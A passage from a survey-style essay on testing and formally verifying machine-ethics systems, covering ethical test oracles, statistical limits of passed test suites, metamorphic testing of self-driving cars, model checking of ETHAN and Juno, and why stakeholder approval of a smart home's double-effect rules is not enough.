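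The first two templates require the tester to know the ideal action, and finding it may be as hard as building the system. Mousavi lists this as an open problem and suggests finding the action with surrogate models, which are simplified substitutes. He also lists the choice of values and of ε, for which he suggests using domain knowledge.

### The ambulance example

Akintunde and colleagues illustrate the deontological template with a self-driving car that learns by radio that an ambulance needs to pass. The car has duties to respect human life, to give way to ambulances and not to damage other cars. Blocking the ambulance has a value of −1, damaging a car −0.5, and hitting a person −2. Giving way without harming anything can be taken as 0.

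In the first published case, the car blocks the ambulance because giving way might damage another vehicle. Giving way is the ideal action because it is worth −0.5, while blocking is worth −1. The shortfall is −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5, which Akintunde and colleagues count as a failure. In the second case, giving way would kill or seriously injure a pedestrian. Blocking the ambulance is now the ideal action because it is worth −1, while giving way is worth −2, so the shortfall is zero and the car passes.

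Akintunde and colleagues do not give a value for ε, but their first verdict requires it to be less than 0.5. The table shows the results for other tolerances and adds two cases of bad driving.

| Situation | What the car does | Shortfall | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way would damage a car | Blocks the ambulance | 0.5 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Giving way would hit a person | Blocks the ambulance | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
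| Giving way would harm nothing | Gives way but damages a car | 0.5 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Giving way would hit a person | Gives way and hits the person | 1 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Raising ε to 0.5 reverses the first published verdict and excuses a car that damages another for no reason. At ε = 1, the car is allowed to run somebody over to let the ambulance through. A tester who chose ε for convenience, perhaps to ignore small variations in driving, could change the ethical standard without noticing.

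The choice of values can also reverse a verdict. One slide of Mousavi's talk gives killing a person −1, damaging a car −1 and giving way +1. If these add up and blocking the ambulance counts as 0, giving way at the cost of a pedestrian's life also scores 0, so the car passes the test whether or not it gives way. A later slide, for the consequentialist template, gives killing −100 and giving way +10, but awards the +10 only if no other car is damaged. Under these values the car may block the ambulance to spare another vehicle, which the paper counts as a failure. The numbers are only illustrations, but they show how easily people who agree on the duties can write down conflicting values.

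Stakeholder review is supposed to catch such mistakes. Suppose giving way carries only a risk of hitting someone, and the tester multiplies the −2 by the probability of a collision. Giving way then scores better than blocking whenever that probability is below 50 per cent. A stakeholder who sees the car pass after taking a 40 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian will probably object. If she would accept a risk of at most 1 per cent, the value of hitting a person has to fall from −2 to −100. The learning program can calculate the new value from the cases she rejects, so she does not need to think in numbers.

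### What a passed suite supports

Suppose now that the stakeholders trust the oracle and that the car passes every test. If the scenarios are an independent random sample of those the car will meet, this supports a definite claim. Let p be the proportion of scenarios in which the car would fail. The probability that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were so large that this probability was below 5 per cent, an unbroken run of passes would be surprising, so the usual practice is to rule out such values. The largest value left is the solution of

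(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

| Random scenarios, all passed | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Researchers ran five experiments with the Asimov governor. Even if they had picked the situations at random, five successes would be compatible with failure almost half the time. With 3,000 passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in a thousand, which may still be too high. If 10,000 cars each met one such scenario a day, that rate would mean ten failures daily. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 1.6 in a thousand. If the developers then repair the car, they need a fresh sample, since the old results describe a different system.

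A low overall failure rate can also hide a serious fault. Suppose that an ambulance needs to get past on one trip in 10,000, and that the car blocks it every time. A random sample of 3,000 trips has a 74 per cent chance of including no such trip, in which case the car passes every test. The bound of one failure in a thousand trips is correct, because the car fails on only one trip in 10,000, but each of those failures could harm a patient.

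For this reason, testers often choose scenarios deliberately. Akintunde and colleagues would use search algorithms to look for conflicts between principles, and such a suite would expose the blocked ambulance almost immediately. But 3,000 passes on it do not justify the bound of one in a thousand, because the suite does not contain situations in the same proportions as the car will meet them. The scenarios may not be independent either. If a program generates 3,000 small variations on one junction, a car that handles the first will probably handle most of the others, and testers may learn little more than they would from a few dozen different junctions.

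A tester who defines a class of difficult scenarios and samples randomly from it can claim the bound for that class, though not for driving in general. Passing a deliberately chosen suite gives no such bound, but it is still evidence in the car's favour, particularly if the suite has exposed faults in other cars.

### Testing without an ideal answer

Recent attempts at automated ethical testing have had to work without an oracle. *Ethics Testing* (2026), which concerns generative AI, still lists this as a major challenge and names fairness testing, which looks for discrimination between groups, as the closest existing practice. A fairness tester can change the gender given for a person and see whether the system's decision changes, without knowing what the decision should have been.

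Tang and colleagues extend this idea, known as metamorphic testing, to the ethics of self-driving cars. They derive four principles from sources including German ethical guidelines for automated driving and the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected millions of decisions from 233 countries and territories. They then turn each principle into a relation that a program can check.

| Principle | Relation that must hold |
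|---|---|
| Equal treatment | The car drives identically if only a trait such as a person's age or gender changes |
| People before animals | The car is less likely to hit a person than a pet |
| Fewest casualties | If one lane has fewer people than the other, casualties do not exceed the number in that lane |
| Respect for traffic rules | The car is more likely to hit pedestrians who are breaking the rules than pedestrians who are obeying them |

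The software takes a scenario from a pool, changes one of its features, runs both versions in a simulator and checks the relations. Tang and colleagues tried this on the automated driver built into VTD, a commercial driving simulator. They started the car at speeds such as 100 km/h so that it could not avoid a collision. When a woman was in front of the car and a girl was in the lane to the left, the car tended to hit the girl. When a person and a boar were on the crossing, it hit the person.

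The second result is a good example of what a whole-system test can find, since hardly anyone would defend it. The first is harder to interpret because the car may have hit the girl either because she was a child or because she was in the left lane. The obvious check is to swap the two pedestrians, but the paper doesn't describe doing this. Tang and colleagues also don't report the number of violations, so readers can't tell how often either result occurred. A black-box test doesn't show the cause either. The driver may have no rule about people and animals at all, and Tang and colleagues leave finding the faulty component to later analysis.

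Their fourth relation also needs scrutiny because it makes no exception for the number of people at risk. It requires the car to be more likely to hit five people crossing at a red light than one person crossing at green. In the survey behind it, 86 per cent of respondents would drive straight on into a girl crossing at red, and 14 per cent would swerve into an elderly woman crossing at green. Some of the 86 per cent may simply have preferred not to swerve. Metamorphic testing does not require an ideal answer for each scenario, but the tester still has to choose the right relations.

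### Searching for informative scenarios

In *SEED-SET*, Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) address a different problem: running realistic tests and asking people about the outcomes both take a lot of resources. Their program builds two statistical models as it runs. One predicts a scenario's measurable outcomes, such as cost or fire damage. The other predicts how much a stakeholder would favour those outcomes, based on choices between pairs of outcomes. The program picks the next scenarios by adding up three quantities: how much a run should reveal about outcomes, how much it should reveal about the stakeholder's preferences, and how highly the stakeholder is likely to rate the result.

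Parashar and colleagues applied this method to simulated power grids, a firefighting drone and a route planner, running each experiment five times. In the larger grid study, where 40 numbers describe each scenario, random sampling and the other rival methods made little progress. They report that their method found test candidates up to twice as good as those of rival methods, with 1.25 times the coverage of possible scenarios.

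These figures measure how well the program finds scenarios that match a stated preference, not how often the drone behaved unethically. For the drone, the preferred scenarios were difficult ones, with a high risk of fire spreading and heavy damage from the chemical it sprays. In the grid study, a "scenario" was a plan for where to install small generators, so a high score meant the plan suited the stakeholder. Because the program uses earlier results to choose later scenarios, the 3/n bound would not apply even if every test passed.

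GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, stood in for the stakeholders and made the comparisons according to a criterion in its instructions. For the grid, it had to favour the plan that better served neglected areas, or the cheaper plan if the two were within 0.5 of each other. Changing the model, its settings or the wording of the instructions made little difference, with average scores between 5.23 and 5.40 in the drone study. This suggests that language models can apply a written criterion consistently. Akintunde and colleagues would ask stakeholders whether the criterion expresses what people want, but Parashar and colleagues involved no human subjects.

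The researchers also assume that a stakeholder's preferences stay fixed and that the tester knows every relevant outcome in advance. They acknowledge that an incomplete list of outcomes can make the testing inaccurate. The drone study measures damage from the chemical, damage from fire and the risk that the fire will spread. It does not record whether anyone is inside a burning building, so a stakeholder who cared most about rescuing people could not express this in the comparisons.

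## The case for combining scenarios with proof

A judgment about what a robot should do in a scenario covers one case, but the developer usually wants the robot to behave that way in many similar cases. A model checker can examine all of them if the developer writes the scenario as a property. Dennis and Fisher (2024) propose using model checking for this as well as for its usual purpose, and distinguish two classes of property. Developers use the first to check that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, often by showing that it always selects the least unethical action according to that theory. They use the second, which are based on specific scenarios, to check that they have identified the right ethical rules.

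The proofs about the Asimov governor belong to the first class. Dennis and Fisher liken this class to verification and the second to validation. In the second class, as in any test of the rules themselves, the expected choice must come from outside the rules.

### Turning a scenario into a property

Suppose a tester writes down a scenario for a smart home: there is a fire, it is two in the morning, the lights are off and the children are asleep. The home should evacuate everyone. As an ordinary test, this checks one combination of facts. To turn it into a property, the tester decides which facts justify the expected choice, keeps those and drops the rest. Here only the fire matters:

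□ ( fire → ◇ evacuate )

The diamond means "eventually", so whenever there is a fire, the home must evacuate at some point. The model checker tries every combination of the facts that the tester left out. If the model contains ten other yes-or-no facts, this one property replaces 1,024 tests. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify a property like this for a smart home, regardless of the time of day or what else was going on. For scenarios that need more detail, they borrow techniques from testing.

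A property that leaves out some of a scenario's facts covers more cases than the original judgement did. Someone who wanted an evacuation at two in the morning may not want one when the only way out is a burning staircase. If the model checker returns that case as a counterexample, the tester has to decide whether the rules are wrong or the property is too broad.

The tester can also specify only facts that the model contains. The Asimov governor's inputs do not include who the person is, so the tester would have to extend the model before stating the scenario of the engineer on her way to the switch.

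### The forced landing

Dennis and Fisher's main example of a detailed scenario comes from ETHAN, a system for uncrewed aircraft that they built with Slavkovik and Webster. According to Dennis and Fisher's 2018 paper, ETHAN treats the aircraft's normal plans as ethical, on the assumption that developers have already tested or verified them. In exceptional circumstances, it requests new plans from a planning system, each labelled with the ethical principles it would affect. ETHAN doesn't veto every plan that violates a principle, because an aircraft low on fuel has to land somewhere.

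It chooses using an ethical policy, a set of principles ranked by how unethical it is to violate each one. Two principles may share a rank, and violating any principle is worse than violating none. In the landing scenario, the aircraft has up to four places to land. The worst violation is harming people, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

| Plan | Principle at risk |
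|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | Do not harm people |

Dennis and Fisher had the model checker try every combination of available plans. Four plans give 15 non-empty combinations, and the policy determines the choice in 13 of them.

| Available plans | Combinations | Choice under the policy |
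|---|---|---|
| Empty field, with or without any others | 8 | Empty field |
| Road, with or without the field with people | 2 | Road |
| Power-line field, with or without the field with people | 2 | Power-line field |
| Road and power-line field, with or without the field with people | 2 | Either the road or the power-line field |
| Field with people only | 1 | Field with people |

One of the properties they describe is that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available:

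□ ( selected(road) → ¬available(empty field) )

They found that the policy was consistent with the behaviour they wanted, although half of the 24 possible strict rankings of the four principles would give the same choices. The last row of the table may trouble some people, but no ranking could change it. If the aircraft should never land among people, the planner has to offer another plan.

The two undecided combinations arise because the road and the power-line field put the same principle at risk. Many people would probably prefer the road, since bringing down a power line could leave a hospital without electricity. A developer could write this preference as a property:

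□ ( selected(power-line field) → ¬available(road) )

When two plans tie, whether the property holds depends on how the program chooses between them. If the program takes the first plan on its list, the property may hold only because the planner lists the road plan first. It is safer to model the tie as a free choice, so that the model checker tries both plans and returns a counterexample. The counterexample shows the developers that their policy does not express the preference for the road.

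In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier conference paper about ETHAN, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues avoid this tie by using finer labels, with higher numbers for worse violations.

| Plan | Concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
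| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |

ETHAN compares the plans' worst violations first and moves down a rank only if plans are tied. The field with people is eliminated at rank 5. The other two plans tie at rank 4, and the power-line field is eliminated at rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road. Within a rank, the comparison ignores severity, so a cracked road surface and a regional blackout would each count as one rank 4 violation.

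### Faults that one class of property misses

The conference paper reports proofs for a different emergency, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The rules of the air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps approaching. The planner then generates three more plans.

| Plan | Concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Turn-right rule (2) |
| Return to base | Collision with an aircraft (4) |
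| Emergency landing | Low-flying rule (2), objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |

Dennis and colleagues let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so the search covered every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. For each of the four concerns, they proved the property that if the selected plan puts that concern at risk, every untried plan risks something at least as bad. The search explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per property on a desktop computer. They call the work preliminary and leave open how well it scales.

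These four properties would not detect every fault. If the left turn has failed, ETHAN should return to base, because an emergency landing carries the same risk of collision and two others. But a faulty program that chose the emergency landing would satisfy all four properties, since returning to base, the only alternative, also risks a collision. Dennis and colleagues mention that further properties of the same kind could establish that ETHAN always picks the most ethical plan. A scenario property would also expose this fault, by requiring that the aircraft never attempt an emergency landing while it can still return to base.

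A third emergency in the same paper shows the opposite problem. A robot aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left and hit the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on towards a crewed aircraft. The text ranks a collision with the crewed aircraft as the worst outcome and damage to the robot aircraft as the least bad, and it reports that ETHAN turns left. But the program printed beside it numbers the concerns in reverse. Under the paper's rule for reading the numbers, that program would send the robot aircraft straight into the crewed one.

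This is probably an error in the printed version, since the reported behaviour is correct. If the running program contained the same error, a proof that ETHAN follows its policy would still succeed, but a scenario property stating that the aircraft never carries straight on when it can turn left would fail. The judgement behind such a property can come from people other than the programmers, since the researchers derived their three emergencies from discussions with a retired fast-jet navigator and a private pilot.

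As with the Asimov governor, the properties concern only what the agent believes. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) claims that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

### Rules that change with context

ETHAN relies on somebody to supply the right policy for each phase of flight. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, describes a system called Juno that changes its ethical rules as circumstances change. The rules need to change because, for instance, having the lights on at night benefits people who are awake but not people who are asleep.

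Each context in Juno has a guard formula, a logical statement that is true when the context applies, such as "it is night and people are awake". Each context also has an update that changes the default rules. Juno repeatedly gathers facts about its surroundings, returns to the default rules and applies the update for every guard that is true. An ethical reasoner then uses the resulting rules to decide which actions are permissible. If two guards can be true together, their updates must not assign different values to the same outcome.

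The researchers tried Juno in a model of a smart home that can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house. One version of the home is utilitarian and permits only the actions with the highest total utility. The other follows a rule, based on Kant, that it may not use people as a means to a goal unless they also benefit from it. When noisy children disturb a parent, the utilitarian home turns on the console to keep them quiet. The Kantian home does this if the parent is wrapping the children's presents, but not if the parent just wants to watch television.

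For the proof, the model checker switched the guards on and off in every possible combination and order. The researchers checked one property:

□ ( B(fire) → ◇ D(evacuate) )

B marks a belief, as in the Asimov proof, and D means that the home has attempted an action. The property held for both versions. The Kantian rule only excludes actions, so the researchers used the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the rest. The second result may therefore depend on utilities too.

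The paper presents this as a way to check that the values most important to stakeholders are preserved in every context. Its evidence covers one such value, safety in a fire. The formula for that value has no deadline, so a home could turn on the games console, evacuate an hour later, and still satisfy it. A developer who wanted an immediate response would have to specify that in the property.

Checking combinations is still worthwhile, because a fault may appear only when several contexts apply together. In one of the paper's examples, people's safety has a utility of 50. Suppose a parent sets the utility of quiet children at 60 whenever there are presents to wrap. The setting works well on ordinary evenings, and the home still evacuates if a fire starts while nobody is wrapping presents. But if a fire starts while the parent is wrapping and the children are noisy, the console scores higher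 than evacuation. Juno's consistency rule would not detect this, because the two contexts assign values to different outcomes. The model checker would return the situation as a counterexample, so the parent could see the setting's effect.

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues accept that users could discover some unwanted effects, such as those of a new attitude to screen time, by trial and error. They consider this method unsuitable where safety is at stake, and note that the law may impose requirements whatever the user prefers. A change of ethical theory also needs a new check, because Dennis and Fisher later found that a Juno home using a different theory would not evacuate in the dark.

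### Comparing the rules with an expert's

Dennis and Fisher use a model checker for both classes of property. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, propose using different procedures for verification and validation. Their example is a care robot whose patient, a competent adult, refuses her medicine. The robot uses her mental condition and the severity of her illness to estimate the risk of physical harm. It can then accept her decision, try again later or try again now.

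| Severity of illness | Mental condition good | Mental condition average | Mental condition bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

The robot accepts a refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if the risk is medium, and tries again immediately if the risk is high. The 12 rules for this behavior use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Each rule also has a certainty factor, which shows how confident the experts are in that rule.

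To verify the rules, Dyoub and Lisi translate them into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from conditions to conclusions as rules apply. They search its reachable states for missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules and find none. This check is much weaker than Dennis and Fisher's first class because it examines the form of the rules, not whether a program follows them. If somebody swapped the responses to low and high risk, the rules would still pass all four checks, even though the robot would pester patients in no danger and give up on those in the most danger.

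Dyoub and Lisi validated the rules by comparing them with a reference model written with experts in the field. The comparison showed that the robot did not consider the long-term consequences of missing the medicine and had no rule for trying again later when those consequences were serious. After adding both, they ran the rules on two cases for which the experts had stated an expected result. A conclusion's degree of truth is the smallest degree among its conditions, multiplied by the rule's certainty factor.

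In the first case, the illness is severe to degree 0.9 and the patient's mental condition is bad to degree 0.8. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.9, so the risk is high to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The experts required more than 0.7, so the rules pass.

The second case applies two rules in sequence. The illness is moderate to degree 0.9, and the patient's mental condition is good to degree 0.8. From these, the first rule, with a certainty factor of 0.8, makes the risk low to degree 0.64. With moderate long-term consequences, the second rule should then recommend trying again later to a degree above 0.7. Dyoub and Lisi report 0.64, so the test fails. They seem to have left out the second rule's certainty factor, also 0.8, which would reduce the result to 0.51.

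They conclude that the model contains errors. But under their formula, even a patient who fully met every condition would score only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is below the threshold of 0.7, so no patient could satisfy the experts' requirement. The fault may lie in the certainty factors or in the threshold. Letting the degrees vary, as a scenario property would, immediately shows that every patient fails, whereas a single failed case might look like the result of something unusual about that patient.

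The method also depends heavily on what the experts thought to include. The dilemma arises because pressing the patient may infringe her autonomy, but neither the robot's rules nor the reference model counts that as a harm. Dyoub and Lisi implemented only the part that calculates risk and left building reference models to future work.

### When proof and experiment disagree

All these methods compare a model with people's expectations. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, also compare the model with a real robot. They test the same requirement with model checking, simulation and experiments, and when the results disagree, they look for a mistake in the models, the requirements or the tools. Their requirements concern safety and function, not ethics, but the method shows how a proven result can fail to hold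 in the real world and how testing can correct it.

In one case study, a humanoid robot hands a person a table leg. It should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is taking its weight. The researchers set a target of 95 per cent successful handovers in a factory and 60 per cent in a research laboratory.

| Source of evidence | Handovers that succeeded |
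|---|---|
| Model checking | More than 99.999% |
| First simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Experiment with 10 people, 100 runs | 88% |
| Adjusted simulation, 500 runs | 87.8% |

The model checker calculated the probability that the property held. The researchers assumed that each sensor was right 95 per cent of the time. The modelled robot could keep checking its sensors for up to 100 seconds, so it almost always succeeded. According to this result, the robot easily met the factory target.

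The simulation showed that the robot might drop the object, a possibility missing from the formal model. But it exaggerated the problem, since the simulated robot lost its grip in about 20 per cent of runs and the real one in only three of 100 trials without a person. In the experiment with people, the grip caused two of the 12 failures, the pressure sensor caused seven, and the system that tracked the person's hand caused three. The robot met the laboratory target but missed the factory one.

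Webster and colleagues used these failure rates to adjust the simulation and then the formal model, after which all three methods agreed closely. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had fitted the models to the experiment. They acknowledge that the match between 87.8 and 88 per cent overstates the simulation's accuracy, since the rates for individual failures differed more. A better test would be to predict the success rate under new conditions, such as with people who had never practised the handover, and then run the experiment.

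A machine-ethics project could use the same approach to check the labels on its plans. ETHAN's landing scenario labels landing on an empty road as a risk only to property. If simulations or flight records showed that cars often appear on such roads before the aircraft stops, the developers would have to include harm to people in the label, and ETHAN would then choose the power-line field. No similar experiment can show that harming people is worse than damaging property.

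### Re-checking preferences at run time

Developers usually do all this checking before anyone uses the system. But Dennis and Fisher expect some systems to adapt to their users' values over time, so a check made in advance may no longer apply. They suggest that such a system could learn its users' preferences, represent them as explicit rules or rankings, and verify itself again against a set of standard scenarios. If the new preferences appeared contrary to standard ethics, it would alert somebody.

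Suppose a smart home infers from a family's cancelled night alarms that they hate being woken. In one of the Juno paper's examples, being awake at night has a utility of −1 and safety has a utility of 50. If the home gradually lowers the utility of being awake to −60, evacuating a sleeping family will score −10, and the home will leave them in bed during a fire. Checking the new figure against the fire scenario would reveal the problem before the figure took effect.

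Dennis and Fisher suggest this for future systems and do not describe an implementation. Juno already has explicit preferences and a model checker that can examine them, but its users write the preferences, and the paper does not describe a home that learns them or starts its own checks. Speed could also be a problem. A home could easily wait for a search like ETHAN's, which took less than half a minute per property, but the Asimov governor's search over three tasks took about three days. During a search that long, the home would have to keep its old preferences or act on unchecked new ones.

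## Whether stakeholder approval is enough

In *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, the slides of a talk, Dennis (2023) asks "So what is there to prove?" once the people who will live with a machine-ethics system have read and approved its rules. Dennis and Fisher present the view that such rules need no further checking as a response to dilemmas. Even when people disagree about the right answer, developers can ask them what they value, and in what order, in the setting where the system will work. In a top-down system, developers turn the answers into explicit rules, which those people can approve. The system is then "correct by construction" because it applies rules that they have already accepted.

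Treating stakeholder approval as enough is attractive because it leaves the decision to the people who bear the consequences and doesn't require anyone to settle a philosophical dispute first. A developer who changed the approved rules because one outcome looked odd would be replacing other people's values with her own. A moderate supporter of this view could accept a proof that the program applies the rules faithfully, and deny only that the rules themselves need checking once stakeholders have approved them.

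But the results that affect people depend on the facts and the method of reasoning as well as the rules they approved. Dennis and Fisher argue that someone can accept all three and still not foresee the result. Their example is a smart home, built with the Juno system described earlier, that would not evacuate people from a fire in the dark.

### The principle of double effect

The home follows the principle of double effect, which originated in Catholic theology and applies to actions with both good and bad consequences. Roughly, a bad consequence may be acceptable as a side effect, but not as the aim of an action or a means to its aim.

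Juno takes its ethical reasoning from HERA, a software library that can judge the same action by several ethical principles. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) illustrates the principle of double effect with a care robot whose owner, Mr Smith, won't exercise. The robot tells him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. He believes this, starts exercising and becomes healthy. His false belief has a utility of −1 and his health +5, so a utilitarian robot would lie. Under double effect, the robot may not lie, because the false belief is the means by which he becomes healthy.

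The principle also gives a plausible answer in a smart home. In *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018) consider an earlier version of the games-console example, in which playing is bad for the child. A home that follows double effect leaves the console off, because the principle forbids using something bad for the child as a means to something good. A family that heard these two examples might well approve the principle.

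### The home's model of causes

To apply the principle, the home needs to know what causes what. Dennis and Fisher's model contains four mechanisms:

- The lights are on if the home turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave the house if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave the house or there is no danger in it.

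The model in Dennis's slides also includes the danger that a fire creates in the house. It assigns a utility of −1 to having the lights on, because this uses resources, and a utility of 10 to people's safety. The intended consequence of attempting an evacuation is that people leave, and that of turning on the lights is that the lights are on.

HERA uses a but-for test, adapted from the work of the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, to decide whether one thing causes another. X is a but-for cause of Y if both are true and Y would be false if X were false. The program sets X to false, ignores whatever would normally make it true, and recalculates everything that depends on it. Suppose the home turns on the lights at night and evacuates everyone. If the program sets "the lights are on" to false, people can't see, so they don't leave and aren't safe. Having the lights on is therefore a but-for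 cause of their safety.

This simple test can give surprising results. In another of Lindner and colleagues' examples, a boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the biggest person into the sea. He would have drowned with the others anyway, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, and this formal version of the principle of double effect permits it.

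### Five conditions and four options

An action is permissible only if it meets the five conditions in the table, which Lindner and colleagues define. In the table, u is utility and x ⇝ y means that x is a but-for cause of y.

| | Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The action itself is good or neutral | u(action) ≥ 0 |
| 2 | No intended consequence is bad | u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended c |
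| 3 | Some intended consequence is good | u(c) > 0 for at least one intended c |
| 4 | Nothing bad is a means to something good | No x ⇝ y with u(x) < 0 and u(y) > 0 |
| 5 | The good outweighs the bad | The utilities of the action's consequences add up to more than 0 |

Dennis and Fisher, who base their version on Bentzen's *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016), print slightly different formulas. Their second formula requires every intended consequence to be positive, although the sentence above it allows neutral ones. Their fourth also excludes bad means to neutral ends. Their fifth adds up everything that is true after the action, whether or not the action caused it, so on a night without a fire, people's safety would count in favor of anything the home did. None of these differences changes which options are permissible in a fire at night.

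The home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both, or do neither. The next table applies the conditions to a fire at night. It counts every unstated utility as zero and treats "both" as a single action with both intended consequences.

| Condition | Lights only | Evacuation only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Action not bad | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Nothing bad intended | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
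| 3. Something good intended | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 4. No bad means to a good end | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 5. Total above zero | Fail (−1) | Fail (0) | Pass (9) | Fail (0) |

Doing both is the only option that saves anyone, and its total of 9 is easily the best. Dennis and Fisher explain that this option fails the fourth condition. Having the lights on is slightly bad, so the home may not use it as a means to make people safe, just as the care robot may not use Mr Smith's false belief. The action would be impermissible even if the lights did only a thousandth of a unit of harm and safety were worth a million.

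Doing nothing fails two conditions if one applies the formulas literally, though Lindner and colleagues think the principle does not apply to refraining from action. The home does nothing in either case, because Juno is programmed to do nothing when its reasoner permits no action. Dennis and colleagues point out that any action Juno performs, other than this default, has been judged permissible, and this is also true of the home in the fire.

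### Faults in the printed example

In the printed example, doing both fails the second and third conditions as well as the fourth. It fails the second because having the lights on is an intended consequence with a utility of −1. It fails the third because neither intended consequence is good, as the lights have a negative utility and leaving the house has no stated utility. The third condition would stop the home from attempting an evacuation even at noon, when people can see without the lights and leaving would make them safe.

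Dennis and Fisher describe only the failure in the dark, and they call the printed model a simplified version, so the program they ran probably differed from it. That program may have treated safety as the only intended consequence of doing both. The second and third conditions would then be met and only the fourth would not, which matches what Dennis and Fisher report. Lindner and colleagues do something similar in the lying example, where the robot intends Mr Smith's health but not his false belief.

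The 2023 slides give different numbers again, as do the slides for Dennis's earlier talk, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. Leaving the house has a utility of −1, and being able to see is worth 0 or 2 depending on the context. With these numbers, leaving the house would be a second bad means to safety, although the Juno paper changes its value to zero during a fire. The slides also summarise the principle as requiring a positive balance and no intended bad consequences, omitting the condition about means that Dennis and Fisher later blame. It is hard to expect a family to spot the problem when the experts' accounts of it vary this much.

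### Moving the cost

The Juno researchers could not agree on a satisfactory way to fix the example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a further consequence of having the lights on. The lights would then be neutral, and the −1 would apply to the electricity they use. One example in the Juno paper already does this.

The table shows the effect on doing both, first with this change alone and then with safety added as an intended consequence of the evacuation.

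| Condition | As printed | Cost moved to electricity | Cost moved and safety intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Action not bad | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Nothing bad intended | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Something good intended | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 4. No bad means to a good end | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 5. Total above zero | Pass (9) | Pass (9) | Pass (9) |

Moving the cost fixes the fourth condition because using electricity doesn't help anyone to see. If the program sets "electricity consumed" to false and leaves the lights on, people still get out. The change also fixes the second condition, at least in the version that allows neutral intentions. It does not fix the third, so the home still does nothing with the printed numbers. After the second change, doing both is the only permissible option of the four.

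The repair is reasonable for lights, since nobody thinks that a glowing bulb is bad in itself. But the same change would excuse the lying robot. Suppose a developer makes Mr Smith's false belief neutral and assigns the −1 to a later loss of trust. Losing trust doesn't make him exercise, so it now counts as a side effect, and the rules permit the robot to lie to him. Most people would say that deceiving him was part of what was wrong. Choosing whether to assign the negative value to the means or to a later effect is a moral judgement, even though it looks like a technical detail, and the people who sign off the rules would have to notice that they were making it.

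### Better elicitation

The example shows that approval is not sufficient, but not how often approval goes wrong, because no family approved this home. Every line of the model looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher admit that they missed the problem because they "had not fully grasped the conditions". A defender of the view could reply that the developers should have worked harder to find out what people wanted, or explained the rules better.

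Dennis and Fisher consider the first reply, which software engineers would call rigorous requirements elicitation, and answer that it isn't always possible, for instance when a system adapts to its users' values after they have started using it. A more basic difficulty is that correct values would not have fixed the problem. Even if an interviewer had correctly established that the family valued safety at ten times the cost of the lights, the home would still have done nothing, because the principle combined those values with a chain of causes in the wrong way.

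Careful review can improve a set of rules. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, experts reviewed each of the care robot's rules separately and then said whether any were missing from the set. One of their suggestions led the researchers to mark which stakeholder each principle applied to. But reviewers of the smart home would have found little to object to in any single rule, and no rule was missing. They would have needed to work out what the rules did together.

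Some of the necessary information is also hard to get from users. Dennis and colleagues originally expected users to specify the goals of each action, but soon realised that this was difficult because it may require a strong grasp of the causal network. They had Juno infer the goals instead, by checking which of the system's overall goals an action would cause. This helps users, but they then approve a model without having specified each action's goals themselves.

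### Explanations and training

Dennis and Fisher suggest that developers could translate the mechanisms into natural language to make sign-off easier, but they still expect many people to miss the problem. An experiment on a different kind of rule supports them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to judge rules for the blue team in a simple game of capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, which is used to state what must be true during given periods. Each participant saw 30 game positions, each with a set of rules, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could obey the rules or whether a plan could obey them and still lose.

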